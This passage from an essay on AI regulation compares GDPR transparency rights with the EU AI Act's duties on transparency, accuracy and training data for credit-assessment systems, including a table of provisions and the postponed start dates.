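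The EU's AI Act covers validity and training more directly. It places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess credit. The table compares three of these duties with the GDPR right.

| Provision | Requirement | What it concerns | Applies to credit assessment from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Content | 25 May 2018 |
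| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output | Content | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare | Whether the model is true | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative training data, as free of errors as possible | How the model was learned | 2 December 2027 |

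The AI Act's duties were set to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

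None of these provisions requires anyone to know *why* a model is true. A provider can measure accuracy for Article 15 with a held-out test and rely on the result without understanding the model. Article 10 concerns the training data, so a provider could comply without being able to predict which model gradient descent will produce.

Article 10 is mainly meant to make models more accurate and less biased. Checking for bias can require sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity, whose use the GDPR restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for some of this checking.

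Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is a question of interpretation in the logician's sense. In the pneumonia project, a provider who had to write down what the recorded deaths measured might have noticed that they measured the risk to patients under the care they received, not the risk of sending them home.
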